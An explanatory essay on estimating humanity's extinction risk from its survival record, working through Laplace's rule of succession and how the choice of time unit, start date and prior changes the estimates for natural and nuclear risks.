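# Choosing the time unit, the trial and the prior when estimating extinction risk from humanity's survival

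## The calculation and the choices it requires

Forecasters can estimate the risk of human extinction from the fact that it has not happened yet. They treat humanity's past as a run of trials, each of which could have ended the species, and use a short formula to convert the number of trials survived into a probability. The method requires no theory of how extinction would happen, so forecasters use it when they lack one, or to get a first figure that they adjust when they consider particular dangers such as asteroids, pandemics or artificial intelligence.

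The calculation usually begins with the age of the species. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this figure as evidence. Humanity has therefore survived 2,000 centuries, and the aim is to estimate from this how likely extinction is in the next one.

The raw frequency, zero extinctions in 2,000 centuries, implies zero risk, which can't be right. By the same reasoning, the first humans could have concluded after a single century that their descendants would never die out. A usable method has to assign some probability to an event that nobody has yet observed, and that probability has to fall as the record grows.

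### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The calculation estimates the hazard rate, which is the probability of extinction per unit of time, given survival until then. A trial is one unit of exposure to the risk, which humanity either survives or does not. If each trial is a century, the probability of extinction per trial, p, is the hazard rate per century.

If the hazard rate is p per century, humanity survives one century with probability 1 − p, and n centuries in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This second probability is the likelihood of the record, which is how probable the observed survival would be for a given value of p. The likelihood of surviving 2,000 centuries is about 2 in a billion if p is 1 in 100, 82% if p is 1 in 10,000, and 99.8% if p is 1 in a million. The record therefore all but rules out a hazard rate of 1% per century, but it barely helps to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from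 1 in a million.

Likelihoods alone can therefore support an upper bound. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the probability of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 87,000. Humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years would have been less than one in a million at the first rate and about one in ten at the second. Estimating the probability of extinction in the next century also requires a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p before accounting for the survival record. Multiplying the prior for each value by its likelihood, then rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, the distribution after accounting for the record.

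Laplace worked through a simple example in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). An urn holds two balls, each either white or black. A ball is drawn, put back, and a second draw is made. Both draws are white, so the urn holds either one ball of each colour or two white ones. Laplace gives these two cases equal prior probability. The likelihood of two white draws is 1/4 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the posterior probabilities are 1/5 and 4/5. The chance of white on the third draw is then 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1 = 9/10. The method for estimating extinction risk from survival is the same, with white as survival and black as extinction. After two trials survived, the chance of extinction in the third is 1 in 10.

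### The rule of succession

The urn allowed only two hypotheses. For the general case, Laplace let the unknown chance take any value from 0 to 1 and treated every value as equally probable, an assumption now called the uniform prior. Textbooks derive the answer from this assumption with an integral, but an argument about ordering gives the same result.

Giving p, the probability of extinction per century, a uniform prior is equivalent to dropping a marker at random on a line from 0 to 1 and letting p be its position. For each century, a point is then dropped at random on the same line, and humanity goes extinct in that century if the point lands to the left of the marker. This happens with probability p because the part of the line to the left of the marker has length p.

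After n centuries the line holds n + 1 objects, the marker and n points. Humanity has survived every century exactly when the marker lies furthest to the left. All the objects fell in the same random way, so each is as likely as any other to be the leftmost, and the marker has that place with probability 1/(n + 1). Hence:

- probability of surviving n trials = 1/(n + 1)
- probability of surviving n + 1 trials = 1/(n + 2)

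The chance of surviving the next trial, given survival of the first n, is the second of these divided by the first, or (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of extinction on the next trial is what remains:

1 − (n + 1)/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 2)

This is the rule of succession for an event that has never occurred. After 2,000 centuries of survival, it gives a probability of 1/2,002, or about 0.05%, for extinction in the next century. By the same argument, the probability that humanity survives m further trials is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For another 2,000 centuries this gives 2,001/4,001, or almost exactly even odds that humanity will last as long again as it already has.

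In its general form, the rule gives a probability of (r + 1)/(m + 2) for an event that has occurred r times in m trials. The uniform prior is commonly interpreted as adding two imaginary trials to the real ones, one in which the event happens and one in which it does not. Statisticians call the first a virtual success, which here means an imaginary extinction. Humanity's record contains no extinctions in 2,000 trials, so the numerator of 1/2,002 comes entirely from the prior, and the record contributes only the 2,000 trials in the denominator.

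### The sunrise problem

The rule's most famous application, predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, has made it look foolish for two centuries. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces the example to David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that anyone who called tomorrow's sunrise merely probable would appear ridiculous. Richard Price responded in an appendix to Thomas Bayes's posthumous essay of 1764. He imagined a person new to the world who grows more confident each time the sun returns but never becomes certain that it will.

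Laplace dated the start of recorded history to 5,000 years ago, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that the odds were 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. In the notation above, the chance that it fails to rise is 1/(1,826,213 + 2).

Critics who quote the figure tend to leave out Laplace's next remark, that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons and sees that nothing can interrupt it at present. Zabell points out that the calculation covers only what repetition alone can establish. Others who used it understood this too. Price warned that his deductions assumed total ignorance of nature, and the English logician Augustus De Morgan described the rule's probabilities as minimums that other knowledge could raise.

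The caveat also applies to extinction, with one difference. Knowing the cause of sunrise can only make a person more confident that the pattern will continue, whereas knowing about the causes of extinction can raise or lower the estimated risk. Geology and astronomy may suggest that natural catastrophes large enough to cause extinction are rarer than 1 in 2,002 per century, but humans acquired nuclear weapons only in the last of the 2,000 centuries, which suggests that the earlier ones are a poor guide. De Morgan's word "minima" would therefore be wrong here, because the rule gives neither a floor nor a ceiling for the risk. It gives the estimate for someone who has the count, a uniform prior and no other information.

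### What the rule assumes about the trials

The derivation used one marker for all the centuries, which assumes that the chance of extinction is unknown but constant from trial to trial. Laplace was clear that without this assumption, as when someone changes the coin at every throw, past throws give no information about the next one. Likewise, if each century brought its own dangers, unrelated to earlier ones, two thousand safe centuries would be no evidence about the next.

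Nineteenth-century writers argued at length over when nature resembles an urn from which observers keep drawing balls. According to Zabell, the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson found the way out in 1924 by dropping the urn and asking instead whether the order of the trials matters. Trials are exchangeable if every ordering of the same outcomes is equally probable, so that the order carries no information. Laplace's rule has this property, as a sequence of four trials shows. Suppose that the second brings a disaster and the other three pass safely. Multiplying the rule's successive probabilities gives

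1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20

If the disaster comes last instead, the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, which is again 1/20. (Extinction itself leaves no later trials to reorder, so the trials here have to concern disasters big enough to cause extinction, whether or not any humans remained for them to kill.)

In 1931 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that, for a sequence that could continue indefinitely, judging the trials exchangeable is equivalent to reasoning as though they all had the same unknown chance, with some prior over its value. Exchangeability therefore justifies learning from the past, but it does not determine the prior, and the figure 1/(n + 2) also requires a uniform one.

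A weaker objection is that humanity will have only finitely many centuries, whereas the derivation seems to assume an endless supply. Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier had answered this by 1799. They considered an urn with a fixed number of balls, drawn without replacement, with every possible mixture of colours equally likely beforehand. They arrived at the same formula, which does not depend on the total number of balls.

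The figure of 1 in 2,002 depends on the coming century being exchangeable with the past 2,000, meaning that it could just as well have come anywhere among them. This is roughly true for asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, since their frequency has little to do with human activity, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues confine their bounds to natural causes. It is very hard to defend for dangers that humans create. To apply the rule to those dangers, an estimator has to look for another kind of trial whose past and future instances are alike.

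### Four choices

Nothing in the formula itself says what to count. Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, met the same difficulty when he used Laplace's rule to forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence, software able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. He counted years of research without success in place of years of survival, and found that his first calculation had rested on several inputs that he could reasonably have set otherwise. For extinction the choices are these:

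- The length of the unit. The same 200,000 years can serve as 2,000 trials or as 200,000, and Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, show that the rule's answer for a fixed period shifts with the way one cuts up the record.
- The start date, the point from which survived trials count. Davidson started in 1956, when AI research is generally held to have begun, because the absence of such software before anyone tried to build it says very little. An estimator of extinction risk can start with the species, but also with the genus *Homo*, with agriculture or with the first nuclear weapons.
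- The clock, the quantity in which to measure exposure to risk. Calendar time is the obvious one. Births and research effort are others, and Robert Harling (2020), in *A toy model for technological existential risk*, tried years, person-years and economic output as stand-ins for the number of technologies that humanity has discovered.
- The prior. Zabell calls the assumption that all values of p are equally likely the "Achilles's heel" of the rule. Before any trial it puts the chance of the event at 1/2, which for humanity means even odds of extinction in its very first century. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, starts at 1/2 as well. To get a lower starting figure, Davidson had to choose a prior for the purpose, guided by common sense and by the history of comparable technologies.

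Davidson also concedes that a constant chance of success per trial is unrealistic for AI research. He keeps the assumption because, he argues, his results depend on his inputs rather than on the framework. Even if he is right, that offers limited reassurance to someone estimating extinction risk, because reasonable people will disagree about the inputs.

These estimates can differ widely. Suppose an estimator treats the great technological transitions as the dangerous moments in human history and counts two so far, the adoption of farming and industrialisation. The rule then gives 1/(2 + 2), or 1 in 4, for extinction at the next transition. If that transition falls within the coming century, 1 in 4 and 1 in 2,002 are rival answers to the same question. They differ by a factor of about 500, although both are based on humanity's unbroken survival and the same uniform prior.

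The larger figure also depends more on the prior. The two imaginary trials make up half of the denominator when the record is two transitions, but almost none of it when the record is 2,000 centuries. Laplace's two-ball urn had the same record of two draws and two survivals, but the chance of failure on the third draw was 1 in 10, because the prior allowed only two possible mixtures and failure was impossible in one of them.

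## Dividing the record into years, generations or centuries

Applied to humanity's 200,000-year record, the rule of succession gives an extinction probability of 1/200,002 when each year is a trial and 1/2,002 when each century is. The first figure is about a hundred times smaller mainly because it covers only the next year, while the second covers the next century. Over the same period, the two estimates are nearly equal. The small remaining difference is due to the choice of unit, and it becomes large when the record is short.

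### Converting between per-year and per-century risk

If the hazard rate is a known constant p per year, humanity survives a century with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, so the chance of extinction within the century is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

Conversely, if the risk per century is q, the risk per year is 1 minus the hundredth root of (1 − q).

When the annual risk is small, multiplying it by 100 gives almost the same risk per century as compounding it. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reports that scientists have suggested a 0.1% risk of extinction per year, and gives the risk over a century as 9.5%, where multiplication would give 10%. The error grows with the risk. At 1% per year, multiplication gives a 100% risk of extinction within a century, while the correct figure is 63%.

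Skipping the conversion is a much bigger mistake. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the natural risk of extinction at probably less than 1 in 87,000 per year, or about 1 in 870 per century. The rule's estimate of 1 in 2,002 per century is less than half that bound, so the two are compatible. Someone who compared 1 in 2,002 directly with 1 in 87,000 might think that the bound rules out the estimate by a factor of more than 40. Their more cautious bound of 1 in 14,000 per year is about 1 in 140 per century.

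Compounding can also mislead when the yearly figure is itself an estimate from the rule of succession. Take a record of 81 years, the time since the first nuclear weapons. With yearly trials, the rule gives a 1/83 chance of the event in the next year. Compounding 1/83 over a hundred years gives 70%, but applying the rule directly to the century gives 55%. Compounding gives a higher figure because it treats 1/83 as the known hazard rate. Under the rule, the rate is uncertain, and the estimate falls after every year survived, to 1/84, then 1/85, and eventually 1/182 for the hundredth year. For the 200,000-year record the discrepancy is negligible, since another hundred years would hardly change the estimate. With a short record, applying the rule directly to the whole century is safer.

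### Ten years without an earthquake

The choice of unit changes the estimate even when the periods are matched. Sevilla and Erdil show this with an invented region where a seismograph has recorded no earthquakes for ten years, and local architects want to know whether the next ten will also be free of earthquakes.

Ada, the chief seismologist, treats the decade as a single trial. She has one trial without an earthquake, so the chance of one in the next decade is 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3. Her assistant Byron treats the same decade as ten yearly trials. His chance of getting through the next ten years without an earthquake is

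11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21

which leaves 10/21, or 48%, for an earthquake. Both answers cover the same ten years, so there is nothing to convert.

If the seismologists divide the decade into N equal parts, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is N/(2N + 1). Dividing it into months gives 49.8%, and finer divisions bring the chance closer to one half without reaching it.

Sevilla and Erdil call this dependence on the unit absurd and trace it to the priors. Laplace's rule assumes a uniform prior for each trial, so anyone who changes the trial also changes the prior. Before looking at the seismograph, Ada gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2. Byron gave a quiet first year 1/2, a quiet second year 2/3 if the first was quiet, and so on, which gives 1/11 for the whole decade. He expected earthquakes to be much more frequent than she did, and after ten quiet years he still does,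 though the difference is smaller.

On this diagnosis, the seismologists' answers differ because they disagreed from the start. They didn't notice because each treated the choice of unit as bookkeeping. One remedy, which Sevilla and Erdil credit to Jonas Moss, is to choose the unit explicitly. The estimator picks one natural unit, sets a uniform prior for it, and converts that prior for longer or shorter trials. Ada could then count in years or days and still get 1/3. But she would have to justify treating the decade as the natural unit for earthquakes, and it is hard to see how she could.

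### How much the unit can change the answer

A general formula shows how much is at stake. Let T be the length of the record, t the period of the forecast and u the unit, all in years. The record then contains T/u trials and the forecast covers another t/u. Under the uniform prior, the chance of surviving m more trials after surviving n is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Substituting T/u for n and t/u for m, then multiplying top and bottom by u, gives

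- chance of surviving the next t years = (T + u)/(T + t + u)
- chance of the event in the next t years = t/(T + t + u)

For Ada this is 10/(10 + 10 + 10), and for Byron 10/(10 + 10 + 1).

The formula also works when the forecast covers only part of a trial, as long as the hazard rate is constant within the trial. If humanity's probability of surviving a millennium is 1 − p, its probability of surviving a century is the tenth root of 1 − p, and averaging that over the uniform prior gives the same expression.

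The unit enters the formula only as an addition to T, so an estimator who counts in centuries gets the same answer as someone who divides time infinitely finely and has a record a hundred years longer. Ada reasons as though the seismograph had been quiet for twenty years, and Byron as though it had been quiet for eleven. A longer unit always lowers the estimated risk because it adds more unobserved years of survival to the record.

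The table applies the formula to the next century, for the whole history of the species and for the 81-year record.

| Length of one trial | Risk in the next century, 200,000-year record | Risk in the next century, 81-year record |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1 in 2,001 | 55% |
| Decade | 1 in 2,001 | 52% |
| Generation (25 years) | 1 in 2,001 | 49% |
| Century | 1 in 2,002 | 36% |
| Millennium | 1 in 2,011 | 8% |
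| The whole record | 1 in 4,001 | 38% |

For the human species, the choice between years, generations and centuries makes little difference to the estimated risk of extinction. Before seeing any record, someone who counts in centuries gives humanity a 1 in 2,001 chance of lasting 200,000 years, while someone who counts in years gives it 1 in 200,001. After 200,000 years of survival, their estimates of the risk over the next century differ by less than 0.05% in relative terms. Even treating the whole of human history as a single trial only halves the estimated risk.

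The 81-year record is too short for the estimates to converge. Adding a century of imaginary survival more than doubles the record and lowers the estimate from 55% to 36%. The 8% in the millennium row is best ignored because it comes from adding a thousand imaginary years to 81 real ones.

The effect of the time unit depends on its length relative to T + t, the combined length of the record and the forecast. Compared with infinitely fine trials, a unit of u years lowers the estimate by a fraction u/(T + t + u). A 5% reduction requires a unit one nineteenth as long as T + t, which is about 10,500 years for the species' record but only nine and a half years for the 81-year record.

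The choice of unit also has a limited effect on the estimate. It would be odd to choose a trial longer than the forecast period, and if u is at most t, the estimate lies between t/(T + 2t) and t/(T + t). The top of this range is never more than twice the bottom, however short the record. A factor of two matters when the estimate is 36% or 55%, but the choice of unit cannot explain larger disagreements unless someone has used a very long unit.

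### A rule that does not depend on the unit

Sevilla and Erdil propose replacing trials with a Poisson process, in which an event can happen at any moment and the average rate, λ, is constant. Over T years the expected number of events is λT, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−λT). The chance of at least one event in a trial of u years is 1 − e^(−λu), so a single prior over λ determines the prior for trials of every length.

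For that prior, they look for a distribution that has the same form whether λ is measured in events per year or per century. Changing the unit multiplies every rate by a constant c, and the density f is unaffected only if c × f(cλ) = f(λ) for every c. Setting λ to 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c, so the density must be proportional to 1/λ. This prior gives equal weight to every tenfold range of rates. A rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 per year is as probable as one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and switching from years to centuries moves every range up by a factor of 100 without changing its weight.

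The trouble is that the tenfold ranges never run out, either towards zero or towards infinity. Their weights add up to infinity rather than to one, which makes the prior improper. Improper priors can still give a sensible posterior if the data rule out both extremes. A long enough observation period rules out very high rates, since they would have produced many events, and a single event rules out rates very close to zero. After S events in T years, the chance of none in the next t years works out as

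(1 + t/T)^(−S)

If S is zero, the expression equals 1 for any T and t, which implies that the event will never happen. Survival has ruled out high rates but left infinite weight on rates indistinguishable from zero. The prior therefore fails for human extinction, because S is always zero when anyone does the calculation.

Cutting the prior off at a minimum rate makes an answer possible again, but the answer depends on the minimum chosen. In the earthquake example, a minimum of one earthquake per ten million years gives a 5% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. Lowering the minimum to one per ten trillion years, a difference no seismologist could detect, reduces the chance to 2.6%.

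Sevilla and Erdil therefore recommend a different formula for events that have never occurred:

chance of no event in the next t years = 1/(1 + t/T)

One of their two derivations, suggested by Eric Neyman, applies Laplace's rule to ever finer divisions of the record. As u shrinks to zero in the formula t/(T + t + u), the probability of the event becomes t/(T + t) and the probability of survival becomes T/(T + t), which equals 1/(1 + t/T).

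The other is a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that favours hypotheses which short computer programs can express. Under each hypothesis, the event first occurs after exactly k quiet periods. The hypothesis gets a weight of roughly 1/k², since larger numbers take longer to write down. After N quiet periods, only hypotheses with k of at least N remain possible, and their combined weight is about 1/N. Those that predict at least N × t/T more quiet periods have a combined weight of about 1/(N(1 + t/T)), so their share of the total is about 1/(1 + t/T). This derivation assumes that the event eventually happens. If the estimator also includes the hypothesis that it never will, that hypothesis gains weight with every quiet period.

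The new formula is (1 + t/T)^(−S) with S equal to 1, so it amounts to adding one virtual success to the record. To treat all cases alike, Sevilla and Erdil add a virtual success even when real events have occurred. If the estimator has deliberately started the record at the first event, they leave that event out of the count, because a record chosen this way was bound to contain it. Multiplying the 1/λ prior by the likelihood of the virtual success, which is proportional to λ, cancels the 1/λ and leaves a flat prior over all rates from zero to infinity. Laplace's prior was also flat, but over probabilities instead of rates. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the virtual success makes low rates artificially unlikely, and that the formula is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

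These choices matter less and less as more events are observed, but forecasters of human extinction will never have a series of past cases to count. Sevilla and Erdil forecast the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile between mid-2022 and the start of 2030. When they use only the three most recent such earthquakes, the 1/λ prior without a virtual success gives 62%, and Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. When they use the fourteen since 1906, the same prior gives 56%, and Laplace's rule, now with yearly trials, gives 60%.

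For the next century, the time-invariant rule gives a risk of 1 in 2,001 on the 200,000-year record and 55% on the 81-year one, the same results as yearly trials. Because it is the limit of ever shorter units, it gives the highest risk that Laplace's rule could produce from a given record. Its estimates are therefore very high for very short records: after one quiet year, it gives a 99% (100/101) chance of the event within the next century, while century-long trials would give about 50%. Sevilla and Erdil advise against using it when the record is much shorter than the forecast. Removing the unit also does not settle the prior, since half a virtual success would give a rule that is just as independent of units.

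The same formula appears in the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), which derives it from the assumption that people observe humanity at a random point in its history. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, rejects that derivation but identifies a prior that leads to the same formula. This prior has a density of 1/T² over total duration, the continuous counterpart of the 1/k² weights above. He argues that this prior is appropriate only for something with no identifiable time scale. To make the point, he offered Gott bets on whether each of six dogs, all more than ten years old, would reach twice its age. The formula gives each dog an even chance. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six had died. Anyone who knows how long dogs live would have expected this, and an estimator who knew of a comparable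 time scale for humanity would have the same reason to use a different prior.

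## Deciding when the record starts

The start date can change the estimate far more than the length of a trial can. A reasonable choice of unit changes the estimated risk by a factor of two at most. Under the time-invariant rule, starting the record with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, gives a 1 in 20,001 chance of extinction in the next century. Starting it with the first nuclear weapons in 1945 gives 55%, about 11,000 times higher.

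Choosing a start date means deciding which past exposure resembles the exposure the estimate covers. Someone who counts from the first *Homo sapiens* assumes that surviving a century 150,000 years ago is evidence about surviving the next one. A longer record is better only if the added years are relevant too. Every living species has an unbroken line of ancestors going back nearly four billion years, but most of those ancestors were microbes, whose survival is poor evidence about the survival of humans. The rule would put the risk at 1 in 40 million per century if the record included them.

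### The bounds from four start dates

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant extinction rate of μ per year, as in the time-invariant rule. They cite fossil studies in which this assumption fits a wide range of species fairly well. The likelihood of μ after t years of survival is then e^(−μt).

They compare the likelihood of each rate with that of a negligible one, 1 in 100 million per year, at which humanity would have had a 99.8% chance of lasting 200,000 years. Because that figure is so close to 1, the ratio is almost exactly e^(−μt). To find the rate at which it falls to some level L, they solve

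μ = −ln(L)/t

For L = 1/10 and t = 200,000 this gives 2.303/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 per year. For L = 1/1,000,000 it gives 13.8/200,000, or about 1 in 14,000.

The 200,000-year figure comes from Ethiopian fossils of anatomically modern humans. The paper repeats the calculation for three earlier start dates: Moroccan fossils from about 315,000 years ago, the split between modern humans and Neanderthals about 588,000 years ago, and the emergence of *Homo*. The table converts the bounds into risks per century and adds the estimate from the time-invariant rule.

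| Start of the record | Years survived | Bound per century, relative likelihood 1 in 10 | Bound per century, relative likelihood 1 in a million | Rule's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopia) | 200,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 2,001 |
| Modern humans (Morocco) | 315,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 3,151 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 430 | 1 in 5,881 |
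| Emergence of *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 20,001 |

Other published bounds differ mainly because they use other levels of L. *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)*, a digest of Toby Ord's 2020 book on threats to humanity's future, states that the natural risk is almost certainly below 0.34% per century. That bound is about half the 1 in 140 in the table and corresponds to a relative likelihood of roughly 1 in 1,000. Ord (2015), in *Will we cause our own extinction?*, put the natural risk below 1% per century and probably below 0.1%.

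These bounds need no prior because they are based on relative likelihoods. A relative likelihood of 1 in 10 means that humanity's survival was ten times less probable at that rate than at a negligible one, not that there is a 90% probability that the true rate is lower. Thomas (2024) points out in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that someone whose prior strongly favoured high rates could accept the calculation and still believe that the rate is above the bound. If the prior odds were a million to one in favour of a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year over a negligible one, 200,000 years of survival would only bring them to about even.

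Snyder-Beattie and colleagues nevertheless describe the risk as "likely" to be below the first bound and "almost guaranteed" to be below the second. Those words describe probabilities, so they rely on a prior, which the paper does not state. The omission matters little in practice, because only a prior that heavily favours high rates would change the conclusion much. With the flat prior over rates that underlies the time-invariant rule, the probability that the rate exceeds the 1-in-87,000 bound is exactly 1 in 10.

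### Risks that our ancestors did not face

The bounds hold only for risks that have stayed constant or declined, as most natural risks appear to have. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord notes that humans lived only in Africa for about 130,000 of the last 200,000 years, so a disaster on that one continent might have made them extinct. They now live on many continents and grow many more kinds of crops.

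Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can offer no similar guarantee for risks that earlier humans did not face, such as nuclear weapons or human-caused climate change. This follows from their mathematics, because if the hazard rate varies, the record limits only its average over the whole period. Suppose the rate was zero until 1945 and has been 1% per year since. Averaged over 200,000 years, the risk from those 81 years is about 1 in 250,000 per year, well below even the 1-in-87,000 bound. Humanity's long survival is therefore compatible with a present risk of 1% per year.

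Disease falls somewhere in between. Pathogens are as old as humanity, but modern travel can spread an outbreak that would once have died out locally. The older record is still partly informative, because we can use it to calculate how much modern conditions would have to have raised the risk to reach a given level. For natural disease to have a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of causing extinction, they would have to have raised the risk to at least 14 times the most cautious bound, or 870 times the tightest one for *Homo*. Ord does not class pandemics as natural risks, because human activity may have made them more dangerous.

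### Survivorship bias

A species can examine its record only if it has survived, so the record may make extinction look less likely than it is. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that Earth's long survival does not show that planet-destroying events are rare, because observers always find themselves in places that escaped them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) make the related claim in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on historical frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that would leave no observers. In the human case, science may have needed most of 200,000 years to develop. If so, anyone with enough science to date human origins would find a long record of survival, however high the extinction rate had been.

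To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add a step to their model, "observerhood", the point at which a species can collect and analyse data on its own survival. They then recalculate the likelihoods on the condition that humanity reaches this point before going extinct. They try four assumptions about how long it takes:

- One chance event brings it about, with the same probability every year. A mutation that made language possible would be an example.
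- One chance event brings it about, but the event grows more probable with time, perhaps because the population is growing.
- Several chance events have to happen in sequence.
- It takes a fixed number of years, with no element of chance.

The effect on the bounds is small under the first assumption, even when observers are extremely slow to appear. In that limit the likelihood becomes

(1 + μt)e^(−μt)

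This equals 1/10 when μt is 3.89 instead of 2.30. The bound for a 200,000-year record then loosens from 1 in 87,000 per year to about 1 in 51,000, a factor of 1.7. The 1-in-14,000 bound loosens by a factor of only 1.2.

The correction is limited because a high extinction rate would also leave observers with a short record. Suppose observers take an average of a million years to appear, while extinction takes an average of a thousand. Very few lineages would produce observers, and those few would do so in about a thousand years, because nearly all slower lineages would die out first. Their scientists would look back on a thousand years of survival. Human scientists look back on 200,000, which remains strong evidence against such a high rate. The second and third assumptions lead to the same conclusion unless they make early observers almost impossible.

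The fixed waiting time is the exception because it rules out early observers completely. If the wait lasts τ years, the likelihood is e^(−μ(t − τ)), so only the years after the wait are evidence, and survivorship bias in effect moves the start of the record to the end of the wait. A wait of 195,000 years leaves a record of 5,000 years, and the bound at a relative likelihood of 1 in 10 rises from 1 in 87,000 per year to about 1 in 2,200.

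Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed wait implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about 1 in 500 million (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). They argue that anyone who accepts luck on that scale should also accept some chance that observers could have appeared early. The models with increasing rates or multiple steps can behave like a fixed wait only with parameters that give observers less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing within 10,000 years.

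They also cite archaeological evidence that art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but that some communities in Africa had them as early as 164,000 years ago. This is good evidence that human culture had no fixed timetable, but weaker evidence that science had none. Writing is only a few thousand years old everywhere, and nobody knows whether those early communities could have developed fossil dating 100,000 years sooner.

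Other species offer a separate check. The largest volcanic eruption of the past two million years was 74,000 years ago, in what is now Indonesia. If humans survived it only by extraordinary luck, other great apes should show signs of a population collapse. Most show none around that time, although eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans may have suffered one.

Thomas rejects the correction altogether, even for a fixed wait. In his view, the adjusted likelihoods take for granted that humanity became observers before going extinct, and ask only what the length of the record adds. But reaching observerhood at all is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. The full evidence is that humans have survived for t years and became observers during that time, and its likelihood is

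(chance of observers within t years, given survival) × e^(−μt)

The first factor does not depend on μ, so it cancels when one compares extinction rates, leaving the original likelihood.

To show why human observers are in no special position, Thomas imagines a Martian whose own species faces no risk of extinction. She studies Earth's history to estimate the human extinction rate. Her existence never depended on human survival, so she has no survivorship bias to correct and uses e^(−μt). A human who knows the same facts differs from her only in knowing that he is the human and she is the Martian. Thomas sees no reason why that should change the human's estimate.

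The argument depends on a disputed starting point. Thomas starts from a person who already knows who they are and matches their beliefs to the ordinary chances. Others start from someone who does not yet know which observer they are, so the number of observers under each hypothesis can affect the answer. Thomas expects this to remain controversial, and Ord told 80,000 Hours that some theories of observer selection could create problems for his own claims. If Thomas is right, the bounds on natural risks are unchanged. If he is wrong, they loosen by less than a factor of two, unless observers could hardly have appeared any earlier than they did.

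### Eighty-one years since 1945

For nuclear weapons the record is much shorter, and the prior has far more influence. The uniform prior's 55% for the next century corresponds to a survival chance of 81/181. The Jeffreys prior adds half a virtual success instead of a whole one, so the chance of survival becomes the square root of that fraction, and the risk is

1 − √(81/181) = 33%

The gap between 55% and 33% comes entirely from the choice of prior. The 81-year record is only weak evidence for choosing between even very different hazard rates. Humanity would have had a 92% chance of surviving those years at 0.1% per year and a 44% chance at 1%, a ratio of only 2.1. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of 67%. With 200,000 years of exposure, the ratio would be e^(0.009 × 200,000), or about 10⁷⁸².

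The factor reaches 10 only after 256 years of survival, which would be in 2201 if the count starts in 1945. A likelihood bound is no more helpful for now, because at a relative likelihood of 1 in 10 it only limits the hazard rate to 2.8% per year, or a 94% risk over a century.

Evidence about nuclear war itself is more informative. John F. Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that 1 nuclear war in 1,000 would cause human extinction. Even Kennedy's lower figure then implies a 1-in-3,000 risk of extinction that year, more than four times their 1-in-14,000 bound on natural risk. But the uniform prior with the post-1945 record gives 1 in 82 for the coming year, more than 36 times the 1962 figure. The two would match only if about 1 nuclear war in 27 led to extinction. Ord,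 after looking at the details of the threat, told 80,000 Hours that he puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 over the next century.

### When to restart the count

For natural risks, each of the four older start dates is defensible. The weakness of starting with *Homo* is that the genus survived while several of its species died out, so its two-million-year record measures how often every human species disappears at once. *Homo sapiens* is now the only one left, so no other human species would survive its extinction. Starting at the Neanderthal split has the same problem to a lesser degree. The choice between the Ethiopian and Moroccan fossils depends on how modern a skull has to be to count, and it changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.6. An estimator who wants a cautious upper bound should use 200,000 years, because a shorter record always gives a higher bound.

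Restarting the count is justified when the danger could not have occurred before the new date. Nuclear war clearly meets this condition, because the risk of it did not exist for nearly all of humanity's 200,000 years. The exact year matters less. The first bombs were too few to threaten the species, so one might start around 1960, when arsenals were far larger, but that would raise the estimate only from 55% to 60%.

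A new start date should apply only to the new danger. Asteroids did not become more frequent in 1945, so humanity's 200,000-year record of surviving them still applies. Multiplying the chances of survival from the two records gives a combined estimate. Including the natural risk of 1 in 2,001 raises the post-1945 estimate by about 0.02 percentage points.

Counting several new dangers separately creates a bigger problem. Suppose an estimator identifies three that all began 81 years ago and applies the uniform prior to each. The chance of surviving all three over the next century is (81/181)³, or 9%, so the estimated risk rises from 55% with a single count to 91%. Humanity has survived the same 81 years in both cases, and the estimate rises only because the prior now adds three imaginary extinctions instead of one. Anyone who splits up the dangers needs to lower the prior risk for each of them.

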